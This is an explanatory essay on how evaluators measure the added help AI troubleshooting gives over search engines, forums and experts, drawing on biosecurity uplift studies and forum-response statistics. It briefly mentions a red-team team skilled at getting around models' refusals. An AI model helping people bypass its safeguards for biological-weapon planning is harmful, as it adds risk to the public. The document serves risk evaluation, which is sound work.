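# How Much AI Troubleshooting Adds to Search Engines, Forums and Hired Experts

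## What troubleshooting is, and why total help differs from added help

Troubleshooting means finding out why an attempt failed and what to change before the next one. Mechanics, programmers and laboratory scientists spend a good part of their working time on it, usually with help from manuals, published methods, web searches, forums, suppliers' support lines or paid specialists. Many now also ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

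Nearly all of this is harmless. A few people, though, attempt projects meant to hurt others, and their attempts fail too. AI developers and government institutes therefore run dangerous-capability assessments, which test how much a model could help with such a project. An assessment can report how much help the model gives in total, or how much it adds to the help the person already had. These two amounts can differ greatly.

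### A cell culture that keeps dying

Suppose a student in a teaching laboratory is growing a common human cell line in plastic flasks. She feeds the cells a nutrient liquid, called medium, and moves them to fresh flasks when they get crowded. Two days after each move, most of the cells are dead.

She first has to notice that something is wrong. Healthy cells of this kind stick to the bottom of the flask, and hers are round and floating. Someone who had never seen a healthy culture might think this was normal and lose a week. Then she has to describe the symptom in detail, because "My cells die" could have almost any cause. A more useful description is "They come loose within a day of each move, the liquid stays clear, and the flasks I left alone look fine." The clear liquid is evidence against bacteria, which usually turn it cloudy. The healthy flasks are evidence against a problem with the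 incubator, which holds all the flasks.

Next she lists possible causes. Perhaps she leaves the cells too long in the enzyme that loosens them from the plastic, or puts too few into each new flask, or uses a bad bottle of medium at the moment of the move. She chooses a test whose result will differ depending on which cause is real: she splits one batch between two flasks, one with her own medium and one with a neighbour's. Both die. She reads this as clearing the medium, more or less, since one flask of each is thin evidence. So she shortens the enzyme step and changes nothing else, because if she altered three things and the cells lived, she would not know which change to keep. Then she tries again and waits two days. If the cells now survive the move and die on the fifth day, she has a second fault, which the first one had hidden. (A fault is one cause of failure that someone must find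 and correct before the project can go on.)

Outside help is more useful at some of these stages than others. Anybody can look up why cultured cells die, but it is harder to look up which reason applies to this flask, and nobody outside the room can notice the symptom for her. An adviser, human or AI, works mostly from what she reports, so the advice will be worse if she describes the problem poorly.

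### Absolute and marginal uplift

Evaluators call an improvement in what a person can achieve "uplift". Absolute uplift is how much more a person achieves with the AI model than with no help at all. Marginal uplift is how much more they achieve with the AI model and their other resources than with those resources alone. A person's counterfactual resources are the help they would use if the AI model did not exist, and the baseline is the set of resources an evaluator compares the model against. Ideally the two match, but evaluators often settle for the internet as the baseline, which leaves out colleagues, support lines and consultants.

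Measured uplift for the same model can vary widely with the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 beginners have the student's problem. With no help, 10 save their cultures, and with only an AI model, 60 do, so absolute uplift is 50 percentage points. With the web, a support line and an experienced colleague, 55 succeed, and adding the model raises that to 63, so marginal uplift is 8 points. If 35 would succeed with the web alone and 61 with the web plus the model, an evaluator using an internet baseline would report an uplift of 26 points.

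A count of correct answers does not measure how much help a model adds to other sources. Suppose a project has twenty faults, and a search or a phone call would resolve eighteen of them. A model that diagnoses only those eighteen scores 90%, but its user still gets stuck on the other two. The user may reach that point sooner, which can matter in a project that takes months. A second model diagnoses only four faults, including the two that no other source would have explained. It scores 20%, but its user can finish the project by resolving the remaining faults with a search or a phone call. An assessment based only on scores would restrict the first model and allow the second.

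How much a model adds also depends on how likely the person was to succeed without it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a model that doubles a success rate of 0.1% adds one success per thousand attempts, while one that doubles a rate of 30% adds three hundred.

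Uplift is also narrower than risk because it measures ability, not motive. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that having the skills for a biological weapon does not necessarily mean wanting to use one.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several that a developer might use, including human performance on the task, the state of the world at some earlier date, and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Under the second baseline, each new model may add only a little over the last while the total keeps rising, which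 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls a "boiling frog" dynamic.

To measure what AI troubleshooting adds to search engines, forums and hired experts, an evaluator needs a baseline without AI, which is getting difficult to arrange. The usual design compares people who have an AI model with an internet-only group, who may use the web but no AI model. However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now have AI built in. Members of the internet-only group can also open a chatbot at home after the day's session. Either kind of AI use makes the baseline look stronger than it is and the model's addition look smaller.

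### Where the comparison came from

Early work on AI and biological weapons mostly showed that a model would provide worrying information if someone asked in the right way. It left open whether that person could have found the same information with a search engine, a question that two studies published in January 2024 tried to answer.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise run at RAND, an American policy research institute. Teams of three researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack under one of four scenarios. The main comparison covered twelve teams. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two had the internet plus one of two unnamed LLMs. Every team had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then scored the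 written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and the study combined the biological and operational scores into a single measure of viability.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with an LLM 3.30. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly two times in three (p = 0.64), and no plan reached the satisfactory range. This is weak evidence that the models added nothing, because only four teams worked without an LLM and their scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. A rough interval for the effect of having an LLM, calculated from the reported t-value, runs from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to ordinary searching, so those teams had the internet plus a rather unhelpful assistant.

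Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had an LLM. An extra team skilled at getting around models' refusals scored highest, although fewer judges scored its plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. The researchers credited diligent reading of published papers for the biological part of that team's plan and gave the model no credit.

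OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, which tested individuals instead of teams. One of OpenAI's design principles was that evaluators should measure the risk from AI by how much it improves on existing resources. Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience took part, along with fifty students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked through five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours, and the human graders did not know which answers had been written with GPT-4's help.

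On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the gain for students was 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. The study does not establish whether experts gain more from AI than students do, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly and the students had the ordinary one. OpenAI also suspected that some of the gain in completeness came from the models' tendency to produce long answers.

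In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the comparison a more general form. They were writing about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and they defined marginal risk as the extra risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. Their framework has six steps. An assessor:

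1. describes the threat and who might carry it out;
2. sets out the risk that exists without open models;
3. sets out the existing defences;
4. looks for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. asks how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. states the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model that repeats biology already on Wikipedia fails at the fourth step, because it only duplicates an existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They noted that these studies might be right as far as they went, but did not show an added risk on their own. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations do not measure models systematically against such baselines.

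Neither of the January studies involved repairing failed work. In the example of the dying cells, RAND's teams would have written a plan for growing a culture, and OpenAI's participants would have answered questions about growing one, at roughly 20 to 30 minutes a question. Nobody had to notice a symptom, test a cause, or come back with a result and ask what to do next. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their method covered only planning, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested only access to information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a laboratory trial run in 2025, reports that the publicly available studies with human participants had largely been limited to planning and information retrieval. The 2024 results may be informative about listing possible causes, which also involves finding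 and organising what others have written, but they are little guide to the rest of the troubleshooting loop.

### The two opening positions

One side argues that AI adds little because the information and the experts already exist. OpenAI's own trial partly supports this view. Its staff found that protocols and troubleshooting advice were easier to find online than they had expected, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold people back. One of RAND's teams said that its model "just saves time" and that a published paper would supply 90 percent of what they needed. Trained people are not scarce either. According to Transformer, the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year.

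The other side holds that AI supplies a patient, responsive adviser whom most people could never get. Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* compares the danger to technical support. He is less worried about fixed knowledge than about a model that walks an average person through a process that keeps going wrong, helping them debug it over weeks or months. He denies that everything necessary was ever on Google, since practical know-how was missing. Jasper Götting, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, similarly argues in Transformer that typing a question and getting an assembled answer is very different from hunting for the pieces yourself and probably failing.

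Amodei also reports that his company's measurements in mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He runs Anthropic, which sells such models, so he has a financial interest in how capable they appear, though he uses the claim to argue for safeguards that cost the company money. He does not describe the measurements in the essay, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant difference in how many beginners completed its core sequence of tasks.

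Much of this disagreement is about what counts as having a resource. The first side counts any answer that exists somewhere, while the second counts it only if this particular person would get it in time and it addressed this particular failure. Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases where older tools existed and reached different conclusions. They judged that open models added little to the free programs attackers already had for finding software flaws. But they found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images, which people had long been able to make with Photoshop, in part because the new models let people with no editing skill make them.

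Biological troubleshooting could resemble either case. A beginner who does not know the name of her problem may not find the page that solves it. Someone with a harmful aim has a further difficulty, because human advisers may ask what the work is for. But a model's advice also has to be right. One of RAND's teams thought its model had perhaps slowed them down, because they had to check its inconsistent answers. In the student's laboratory, each confident wrong diagnosis would waste another two days and another flask of cells.

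## Calculating the added help, from one fault to a whole project

The two sides disagree partly because they subtract different things. Let R stand for a person's counterfactual resources: a search engine, say, or a search engine plus some forums and a paid specialist. For one fault, the marginal uplift is

P(fixed with AI and R) − P(fixed with R)

where P is a probability. An evaluator who uses the formula has to write down what counts as part of R, which at least makes the disagreement visible.

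The worked examples below use invented numbers, as illustrations. Figures from real studies come with the name of the study.

### A hundred faults

Take 100 faults from ordinary laboratory projects. A web search is enough to fix 40. Reading forums fixes 10 more, a hired expert fixes another 25, and the last 25 defeat all of them. An AI model fixes 60 of the 100, spread like this:

| What fixes the fault without AI | Faults | Of these, the AI model also fixes |
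|---|---|---|
| Search | 40 | 30 |
| Forums, where search fails | 10 | 7 |
| Hired expert, where both fail | 25 | 15 |
| None of these | 25 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The model adds 60 fixes for someone with no other help, assuming that person could fix nothing alone. Someone with a search engine can already fix 40 faults. The model can fix 30 of those and 30 others, so it adds 30. It adds 23 for someone who also reads forums, and 8 for someone who has the expert as well as both of those.

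The gain is always the model's score minus the overlap, which is the number of faults that both the model and R would fix. The overlap can't be calculated from the two scores alone. If R fixes 75 faults and the model fixes 60, the gain could be anywhere from 0, if R also fixes all 60, to 25, if the model fixes every fault R missed. The model fixes 75% of the faults that search can fix but only 32% of those that no other source can fix. Assuming that it fixes 60% of the 25 leftover faults would therefore put the gain at 15, almost twice the true figure.

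Real models may well behave like this, since they learn from much of the text that search engines index. Studies outside troubleshooting have also found that people and models tend to succeed on the same cases. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), people working with a model did better than either did alone, but only by about 3–4%, largely because only one of them could handle the case in few instances. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds, across several forecasting benchmarks, that the errors of people and current models do not differ in the way that would make combining their forecasts worthwhile. Prompting the models to make different mistakes helped little.

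In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without LLMs. The LLM group did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. On the eighth, a virology design exercise, everyone received the key published paper, and the internet-only group scored 0.582 against the LLM group's 0.534, which was not a statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the LLM group's advantage, because finding the paper was a large part of the work. That fits the idea of overlap, but the exercise also had other problems, as some models refused to answer and the participants' instructions lacked a required section.

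*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes an internet baseline as typical. With that baseline, an assessment of the example would give a figure of 30, or 23 if its participants read forums. Either figure is right for a person who has nobody to ask, but too high for one who can afford the expert. To get a single number for everybody, an evaluator has to weight these figures by how many people have each set of resources.

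The same subtraction gives the expert's added help. The expert can fix 25 faults that search and forums can't, but only 10 that search, forums and the model can't. So a model that rarely beats an expert can still remove much of the need to hire one.

### When the user has to choose

These gains assume that the user can tell right advice from wrong. If a forum post identifies the medium as the cause and the model identifies the enzyme, the user has to pick the right one every time to get the full gain. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes earlier work that treats ideal choices between the human's recommendation and the AI's as the theoretical limit on what any human-AI team can achieve. The figures of 30, 23 and 8 are upper bounds because they also assume ideal choices.

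To see how far a real user might fall below these figures, suppose that R and the model each offer an answer to every fault, right or wrong, and the user can act on only one. For a person with search, forums and the expert, those sources are right and the model is wrong on 23 faults, while the model is right and those sources are wrong on 8. If she always believes the model, she fixes 60 faults instead of 75, so her marginal uplift is −15. If she tosses a coin whenever the two disagree, it is −7.5. To break even, she has to pick the right answer for 23 of these 31 faults, or about 74%.

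The model is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so a person with only a search engine needs to pick correctly in just 25% of them to break even. If he chose by coin toss, he would expect to get 10 more faults right than he would without the model. Bad advice does the most harm to people who already had good advice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result with a formal model of a person who misuses AI advice. In the model, a weak AI leaves the person worse off than working alone when its information overlaps heavily with the person's own. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations did somewhat worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and beat both in only 30% of cases. That is a stricter test than marginal uplift, since a combination can do worse than the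 AI alone and still beat the unaided person. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies an improvement, but a treatment's effect can be zero or negative, as with the uplift of −15 that the formula gives.

The upper bound holds only for a user who chooses between ready-made answers. In a conversation, the model might ask whether the flask caps were loose, and the user might then notice something that neither had thought of. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) allows that a team may settle on an answer that neither the person nor the AI first proposed. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* does not include such dialogue in its mathematical limits. A model that patiently talks the problem through with the user could therefore add more than 8.

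The user can also test the advice by experiment. If a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, she can try the other suggestion next, as long as she has time and materials. How often this happens depends on the user. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, partly because they can judge the model's answers.

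### From one fault to a project

Suppose a person must fix six faults to finish a project, and fixing one doesn't change her chance of fixing the others. If she fixes each with probability 0.70, she finishes with probability 0.70⁶, or about 12%. If the model raises her chance on each fault to 0.78, she finishes with probability 0.78⁶, or about 23%. An 8-point gain on each fault therefore raises her chance of finishing the project by about 11 points, nearly doubling it.

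The effect changes with the number of faults, again as an illustration:

| Faults in the project | Finishes without AI (0.70 each) | Finishes with AI (0.78 each) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% | 8 points | 1.1 |
| 3 | 34% | 47% | 13 points | 1.4 |
| 6 | 12% | 23% | 11 points | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.6 points | 8.7 |

The ratio keeps growing as the project gets longer. But the difference peaks at three faults and then shrinks, because hardly anyone finishes a very long project with or without the model.

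The six-fault project might also include a hands-on step that the model cannot help with, such as a delicate manipulation that the person gets right one time in ten. Both success rates would then fall to a tenth of what they were, to about 1.2% and 2.3%. The ratio would still be 1.9, but the gain would be only about one percentage point.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera uses the same compounding to argue that AI help matters little. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of overall success, and improving some of them leaves the overall odds extremely low. The odds do stay low, but they can still rise several times over. If a model raised three of the seven steps from 50% to 80%, the overall chance would increase about fourfold, from 0.8% to 3.2%. How reassuring a 3.2% chance is depends on how many people try.

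### Ratio or difference

The ratio is the better number to report while part of the chain is still unknown, because any separate step that the model doesn't affect multiplies both success rates by the same amount and cancels out. An evaluator who has tested the six faults can therefore report 1.9 without knowing how hard the hands-on step is.

Risk modellers rely on this kind of multiplication. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits misuse into the number of people who try, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the harm from a success. It estimates each part first without LLMs and then with them, and then combines the parts. Modellers could use a ratio from a troubleshooting study directly in one part of such a model.

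For a decision about harm, the difference usually matters most, because it counts extra successes. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, defines one threshold of concern as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a complex virus. He roughly estimates that there are 20 million such graduates and that 1% could do it already. Reaching the threshold would raise that share to 11%, a ratio of 11, and add about two million people. He also assumes that the share among biology PhDs would rise from 20% to 40%. That difference is larger, at 20 points, and the ratio is only 2, but the rise would add just 30,000 people because there are only about 150,000 biology PhDs. Neither the ratio nor the percentage-point difference is enough to calculate these totals, because both leave out the size of the group.

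Zhang and colleagues' abstract says that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase. This can mislead readers because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and when a treatment helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of success rates. The effect in the study was still large, with accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times higher, or 12 percentage points.

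The simplest remedy is to publish an interval and both success rates, from which readers can calculate whichever number they need. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also puts more weight on the size of an effect and its interval than on whether the effect is statistically significant. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, 5.2% of the LLM group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, a ratio of 0.79. But Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to more than a doubling.

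### Faults that go together

The six-fault calculation assumes that faults are independent, but real faults often are not. A single bad bottle of medium can cause three failures at once, and a careful person is likely to be careful at every step.

If either all six faults were fixed or none were, the project would have the same chance of success as a single fault. That chance would rise from 70% to 78%, a gain of 8 points and a ratio of only 1.1.

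Differences between people also affect how many finish the project, though this is less obvious. Suppose half of the people fix each fault with probability 0.90 and the other half with probability 0.50. The average is still 0.70, but 27% finish the six-fault project, compared with 12% when everyone has a 0.70 chance per fault. Nearly all the finishers come from the stronger half. A model can raise the average to 0.78 in different ways. If it gives everyone 8 more points per fault, the share who finish rises from 27% to 46%. If it gives 16 points to the weaker half and none to the stronger half, the share rises only to 31%, because most of the weaker half still fail to fix at least one fault.

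The laboratory trial shows some sign of this. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran it, describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the published success rates gives about 2% for the LLM group and 1% for the internet-only group, but 5.2% and 6.6% actually completed all three. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so the success rate for virus production already includes cell culture, and the product counts it twice. Leaving cell culture out raises the predictions to about 3% and 2%, which is still too low. The remaining gap is most likely because people who did well at one task tended to do well at the others. But only nine people completed all three, so luck may explain some of it.

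*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports a much wider gap in a model of cyberattacks. Multiplying its estimates for the separate phases of one kind of attack gives an 8.4% chance of completing the attack, while evidence about the attack as a whole gives 60%. The paper calls this an open question. Dependence between phases might explain part of the gap. The two numbers may also describe different levels of capability, because the phase estimates date from 2025 and the 60% refers to a newer AI model.

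One response is to measure completion of a whole project directly where feasible, and to multiply across steps only for parts that nobody can test. Murray and colleagues instead try to avoid such problems when they draw up the chain of steps. They leave out steps whose outcome would change the path that follows, and steps that would count the same failure twice. They also warn against dividing the chain too finely, because experts who estimate many narrow steps may each imagine a different route, and the combined number may then not describe any route that someone could take.

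### Waiting for an answer

Faster advice can also help by letting a person try more times before a deadline. Suppose someone has 12 weeks, each experiment takes two weeks and has a 20% chance of working, and she asks for advice after every failure. If each answer takes two weeks to arrive, she can run three experiments, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If answers are immediate, she can run six, and the chance is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. The 25-percentage-point gain comes entirely from speed, since each experiment is as likely to work as before.

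With immediate answers, each experiment would need only about a 10.6% chance of working to give the same 49% chance of success after 12 weeks. So for somebody in a hurry, a model whose advice is about half as good as the expert's could be just as useful as an expert who takes two weeks to reply.

This advantage shrinks when time is plentiful. With 48 weeks, the two success rates are 93% and over 99%, so speed adds only 6 percentage points. It also shrinks when experiments are slow, because the wait for advice is then a small part of each cycle. Someone with materials for only three attempts gets no extra attempts from faster answers, though she finishes sooner. The calculation also assumes that each attempt has the same 20% chance of success however many have failed before, but extra attempts help much less if a person keeps missing the same fault.

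Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, make time the only way in which an AI assistant can add risk. In their model

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests an amount of time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. (An "attempt" here is a person's whole project, which must last more than two weeks.) The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient people. Uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it.

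Suppose, in the waiting example, that half of the people give up after four weeks instead of 12. In four weeks they can run one experiment if advice is slow and two if it is immediate, so immediate advice raises their chance of success from 20% to 36%. Averaged over both halves, the chance of success rises from 34% to 55%, an uplift of about 20 points instead of 25. An assistant could also change f(t) by keeping people from giving up, but Clymer and colleagues hold f(t) fixed. They say that some of their assumptions are false, and they aim to choose ones that err on the side of caution.

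In the laboratory trial, the LLM group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than the internet-only group and needed fewer attempts. The other tasks showed no significant difference in time. The trial cannot show how much a person gains by no longer waiting for human advice, because participants could read forums but not post on them, and the trial blocked email and messaging. The six-day difference comes from comparing AI with reading, and a comparison with a support line that takes days to reply might give quite a different result.

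### Inputs that evaluators rarely measure

Most evaluations supply only a few of the numbers these calculations need. Murray and colleagues base their estimates mainly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. They consider studies of people working with and without AI more comprehensive, but expensive, tied to one model and soon out of date. A benchmark score corresponds to the 60 in the hundred-fault example. It doesn't measure which faults R would have fixed or whether the user would have believed the right answer.

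When modellers lack data, they ask experts. Clymer and colleagues would ask specialists to estimate the number of attempts, the time people invest and the chance of success without AI, and they call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Expert judgement can at least catch large errors. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and he objected to all three. But he was one reviewer in one field, and there are far more past cybersecurity incidents to learn from than sabotaged or failed biology projects.

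Waiting times should be among the easier gaps to fill, because an evaluator could ask support lines and forums harmless questions and record how long the answers take. The number of faults in a typical project is harder to estimate, because people rarely write up their failures and one fault can hide another.

Measuring overlap requires a test that gives every source the same faults and records which ones each source fixes. Zhang and colleagues come fairly close, since their novices, experts and models worked on several of the same benchmarks. But they compare average scores, and two groups with the same average may have solved quite different problems. Their experts also answered the questions themselves rather than advising a novice. The test would also have to be large. If a model fixed 8 out of 100 faults that every other source had failed to fix, the 95% interval for the true rate would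 still run from about 4% to 15%.

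## Protocols, search engines, forums and support lines

A beginner who cannot afford a consultant can still use published protocols, a search engine, videos, forums and the supplier's support line. These cost little or nothing, so they belong in R for most people. But they stop helping at different points in the troubleshooting loop, and what an AI model adds depends on where the person is stuck.

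### Written procedures

A protocol describes a procedure step by step, and a methods section is the shorter account in a research paper. Both help most before anything has gone wrong. Once the student's cells are dying, she can still compare her work with the protocol, for example by checking her time for the enzyme step if the protocol gives one. Some protocols also include a table of common symptoms and their likely causes. But a protocol only describes what should happen, so she has to notice for herself that she is doing something different.

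Written procedures also leave out necessary details. Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat key experiments from influential papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team chose 193 experiments from 53 papers and could not write a complete protocol for any of them from the paper alone. For 17 experiments, the team needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers for materials, but for 39 it needed what it classed as strong or extreme clarification.

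So the team asked the original authors, who were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments and unhelpful or silent for 32%. Some replies contained little detail, such as one that described a procedure by saying "a standard procedure was used". Larger requests got only slightly worse help (a correlation of −0.20), so the amount of work involved explains little of the difference in helpfulness. The team took an average of 30 weeks from choosing a paper to submitting a protocol for peer review, though that includes its own design work as well as the wait for replies.

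A complete protocol did not prevent failures either. The laboratories started 76 experiments from peer-reviewed protocols, and 51 of the experiments needed changes along the way. The teams made all the necessary changes in 21 of those 51. In one case, tumour cells that should have shown up on a scanner gave no signal. The cells had glowed strongly before the team injected them into mice, and the disease was progressing, so they were evidently present. The team selected the brightest cells, ran a pilot study to find out when a signal would appear, and completed the experiment. In another case, the team gave up after several attempts, despite obtaining new materials and following suggestions from the original authors.

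People can still repeat some published work, despite the figure of zero in 193. The team wanted to match each original experiment closely, while someone who only wants a living culture can substitute whatever works. The team also picked new research, and far more people have used the instructions for growing a common cell line. An experienced laboratory can often fill a gap from habit. For one experiment, the replicating laboratory used its own standard approach where the paper gave no details. The same omission could stop a novice, who has no standard approach to use.

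The figures for authors' help may not apply to other people. Errington and colleagues were part of a known project asking about published results, and some authors declined because they questioned the value of replication. I would guess that a stranger with no institutional affiliation would get fewer replies, though he might get more if authors felt less threatened. The project didn't test this.

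### Searching for a symptom

A search engine is good at suggesting causes if the user can name the symptom. The student might type "cells floating after moving to new flask". A trained person would type "poor attachment after passaging", or go straight to "over-trypsinisation", the usual name for leaving cells too long in the enzyme. That last search leads directly to pages about her problem, but she would need to know the diagnosis to type it. This handicap is smaller than it used to be, because search engines now match meaning as well as exact words. It is also smaller for common problems, which another beginner has probably described in the same words.

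She then has to choose among the results. A search about dying cells brings up pages on contamination, old medium, rough handling and faulty incubators, and she has to work out that the clear liquid and healthy flasks rule some of these out. An AI model can take her untidy description and weigh those details for her, or ask for the ones she left out. This is probably its main advantage over search for a novice, but it matters much less to someone who already knows the vocabulary.

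Video helps novices notice that something is wrong, which is where text is weakest. A few seconds of footage of a healthy culture would show the student that hers is unhealthy. Footage of an experienced person's hands can also convey some tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down), such as how gently to rinse a layer of cells. However, most instructional videos show a procedure going right, and they can't examine the student's own flask. An AI model that accepts photographs can check a picture of the flask, provided the fault is visible in it. An evaluator who gives the comparison group only written material leaves out a source that may supply what novices lack.

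### Reading old answers and posting new questions

A forum user can read existing threads or post her own question. Existing threads are available immediately, but they are about other people's problems. If she posts, she gets advice on her own problem, but only if someone replies.

Someone who finds an old forum thread immediately sees the best answer, which the person who asked may have waited a long time for. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) examines Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites whose largest member is Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Many questions on these sites receive their best answer (the one users score highest) within minutes, but for 10% of Stack Overflow questions, the best answer takes more than a year to reach the top.

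Answers also go out of date. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that users updated only 20.5% of the answers that someone had identified as obsolete. More than half of the obsolete answers (58.4%) were probably already obsolete when posted, so a recent date is weak evidence that an answer is current.

Votes also don't guarantee that an answer is right. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), a study of a forum for the Ethereum blockchain, cites earlier work in which users' scores did not distinguish secure code from insecure code. On ResearchGate, a social network for academics, *Answer quality characteristics and prediction on an academic QandA site* finds that peers rate an answer more highly when it is longer, arrives sooner and comes from someone with more authority. Those may be reasonable signs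 of quality, but nobody tested whether the advice worked.

Anyone who posts a new question has to wait for a reply, and published waiting times differ widely. *Assessing the Performance of Question-and-Answer Communities Using Survival Analysis* (2014) repeats a well-known early finding that Stack Overflow users answered more than 92% of questions, in a median time of 11 minutes. *Technical Q&A Site Answer Recommendation via Question Boosting* (2022) gives an average wait of 104 days for questions about the Python programming language. Both figures can be true of the same site, because a few answers that arrive years late raise the average but barely change the median. For a person with a failed experiment, the median and the share of questions that never get a useful reply are more informative than the average.

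That share depends on what counts as an answer. Stack Overflow's *The Horror of No Answer* (2010) explains that the network counts a question as unanswered until a reply has at least one upvote. Under a looser definition, any reply is an answer, and under a stricter one, only a reply the asker has marked as the solution is. In a sample of 1.58 million Stack Overflow questions in the 2022 study, about 14% had no reply and 51% counted as resolved.

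Other technical forums also resolve roughly half of their questions. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers the forum for Galaxy, a platform that many biologists use to analyse data. Of 6,226 discussions, 3,270 (53%) reached an accepted answer, and the median time to reach one was between about 9 and 36 hours for the kinds of discussion the paper compares. *Software Engineers' Questions and Answers on Stack Exchange* (2023) finds that the share of questions without an accepted answer on a Stack Exchange site about software engineering rose from 32% in 2011 to 56% in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. These figures understate how often forums help, since some people fix their problem and never return to mark the answer.

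The evidence on ResearchGate is thinner. *Information exchange on an academic social networking site* (2015) sampled questions from three disciplines, one of them the history of art, and reports a median wait of about 15 hours for the first response and a median of seven responses per question. Yet *Which US and European Higher Education Institutions are visible in ResearchGate* (2018) cites a study of 2013 data in which most questions got no answer. Neither result reliably indicates what the student could expect if she asked about her cells. The programming sites are a poor guide too, because anyone there can run the faulty code a programmer pastes into a question, but nobody reading her question could test her culture.

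If she does get a reply 15 hours after each failure, she could fit about 32 attempts at her two-day experiments into 12 weeks, instead of 42. For someone whose experiments take two weeks, the same delay lengthens each cycle by less than 5%. Getting no reply is a bigger problem for both of them, and in that case a model that always answers has an advantage even if many of its answers are mediocre.

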